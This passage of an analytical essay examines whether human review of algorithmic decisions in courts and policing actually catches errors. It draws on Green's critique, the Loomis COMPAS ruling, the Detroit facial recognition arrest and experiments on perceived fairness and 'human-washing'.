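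His argument starts from evidence that people are bad at judging algorithms. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. If reviewers cannot stop the errors, a promise of human review gives officials and the public a false sense of security about a system they might otherwise have rejected. When the system causes harm, its managers and vendors can blame the reviewer.

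Green's example of false security is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in the Loomis case. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because if the score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

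His example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Even excellent reviewers cannot make a system with that error rate reliable. Out of 100 matches, 96 would be false. Reviewers who caught 90 percent of those would still approve about 10, along with at most 4 correct ones, so at least seven in ten approved matches would be wrong.

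The investigators were still careless, as Green concedes. But their superiors had chosen a system that required almost superhuman checking.

Green overstates how badly people review. He argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, which may be true of a risk score but is not true of a quotation with a link to its page. The law students in Los Angeles caught more than half of their assistant's mistakes. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on reviewers being useless, though. Officials will adopt systems they shouldn't if they assume that reviewers catch 95 percent of the errors when they actually catch 50 percent.

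This criticism applies less to the AI Act than to a law that only requires a human decision-maker. The Act gives duties to providers and deployers instead of leaving everything to the reviewer, and it treats oversight as one requirement among several, meant particularly for risks that remain after the others have been applied. But Articles 14 and 26 do not stop a deployer from giving reviewers too many cases and then disciplining the one who misses an error.

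Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned form of human review works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only if it had provided that evidence and received approval.

This would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the system. The Los Angeles trial shows that an agency can collect much of the evidence from old files before anyone's case depends on the system. The drawback is that the existing procedure may be bad too, as it was at the Los Angeles court, so an agency that waits for strong evidence about a new system should have to report how many errors it makes now.

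### Accountability, reasons and appeal

Defenders of human review can reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. A judge who signs an order is responsible for it, gives reasons that the losing party can challenge, and can be overruled on appeal. Someone who has lost a home or a job because of a decision may reasonably want a person to be responsible for it, even if a machine would have been right slightly more often.

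Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* adds conscience, the ability to recognise that a technically correct outcome is unacceptable and to look for a lawful way to avoid it. This ability has little to do with how often reviewers catch AI errors, since the AI may have made no mistake about the law.

Accountability can correct errors that review misses. The two American judges withdrew their faulty orders because there was someone with standing to complain and someone with the authority to act.

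These are good reasons to keep a person in charge, but each depends on conditions that a law cannot create just by naming a reviewer. Holding reviewers accountable is fair only if they had the time, information and power to decide differently. Otherwise it becomes the blame-shifting that Green describes. An appeal depends on the losing party noticing the error, and most defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases never respond to the lawsuit. Risk scores can also influence a reviewer's conscience. Green cites experiments in which they led judges, law students and lay people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

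Giving reasons is the least certain advantage of a human reviewer, because a language model can write them too. *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found that sufficiently individual reasons improved the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than they did for human decisions, and largely closed the gap between the two. If a judge signs reasons that a chatbot wrote, they may not be the judge's own. An appeal court can still test whether the reasons are sound, but not whether the judge considered them.

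### How little review it takes to seem fair

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia note in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, and that many may consider a machine's procedures unfair. Some of the same researchers later tested whether a human reviewer would solve this problem.

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which a total of 7,651 participants rated the fairness of decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. According to NJB's seminar announcement, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the researchers also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief.

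Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human alone. Adding a human reviewer removed the difference, even when the reviewer barely scrutinized the case. It removed all of the difference among white and conservative participants but only part of it among Black liberals, so a court cannot assume that a reviewer will reassure everyone.

People seemed to want more human involvement in an earlier study. Langenbach, in *How does computerization of decision making affect perceptions of fairness*, reports that they preferred a combination in which humans remained highly involved. But that study included arrangements in which nobody could overturn the algorithm, whereas the reviewer in the 2026 experiments always had the final say. People may care more about whether a human can overrule the algorithm than about how carefully that human reviews its decisions.

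The participants judged descriptions of other people's cases. Someone who has just lost their own case after a two-minute review might be less forgiving, especially if they learned that the reviewer had missed an obvious error. An experiment that told participants the reviewer's catch rate would show whether they are indifferent to poor review or assume that any review works.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Their results support part of Green's argument, because a reviewer who adds almost no protection can still make the procedure seem as fair as a human decision. If reviewers catch few errors, people will trust the court because of a safeguard they are not getting, and may be less likely to challenge a wrong decision.

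Checking debt files as slowly as the student auditors did would take the Los Angeles court thousands of extra hours a year. If the findings of Chen and colleagues carry over to debt cases, those hours would hardly make the process seem fairer, however many wrongful judgments they prevented, so public opinion would give courts little reason to pay for them. A court under pressure to save money could cut the time per case without losing public confidence, and the extra errors might never be discovered unless somebody was measuring the catch rate.
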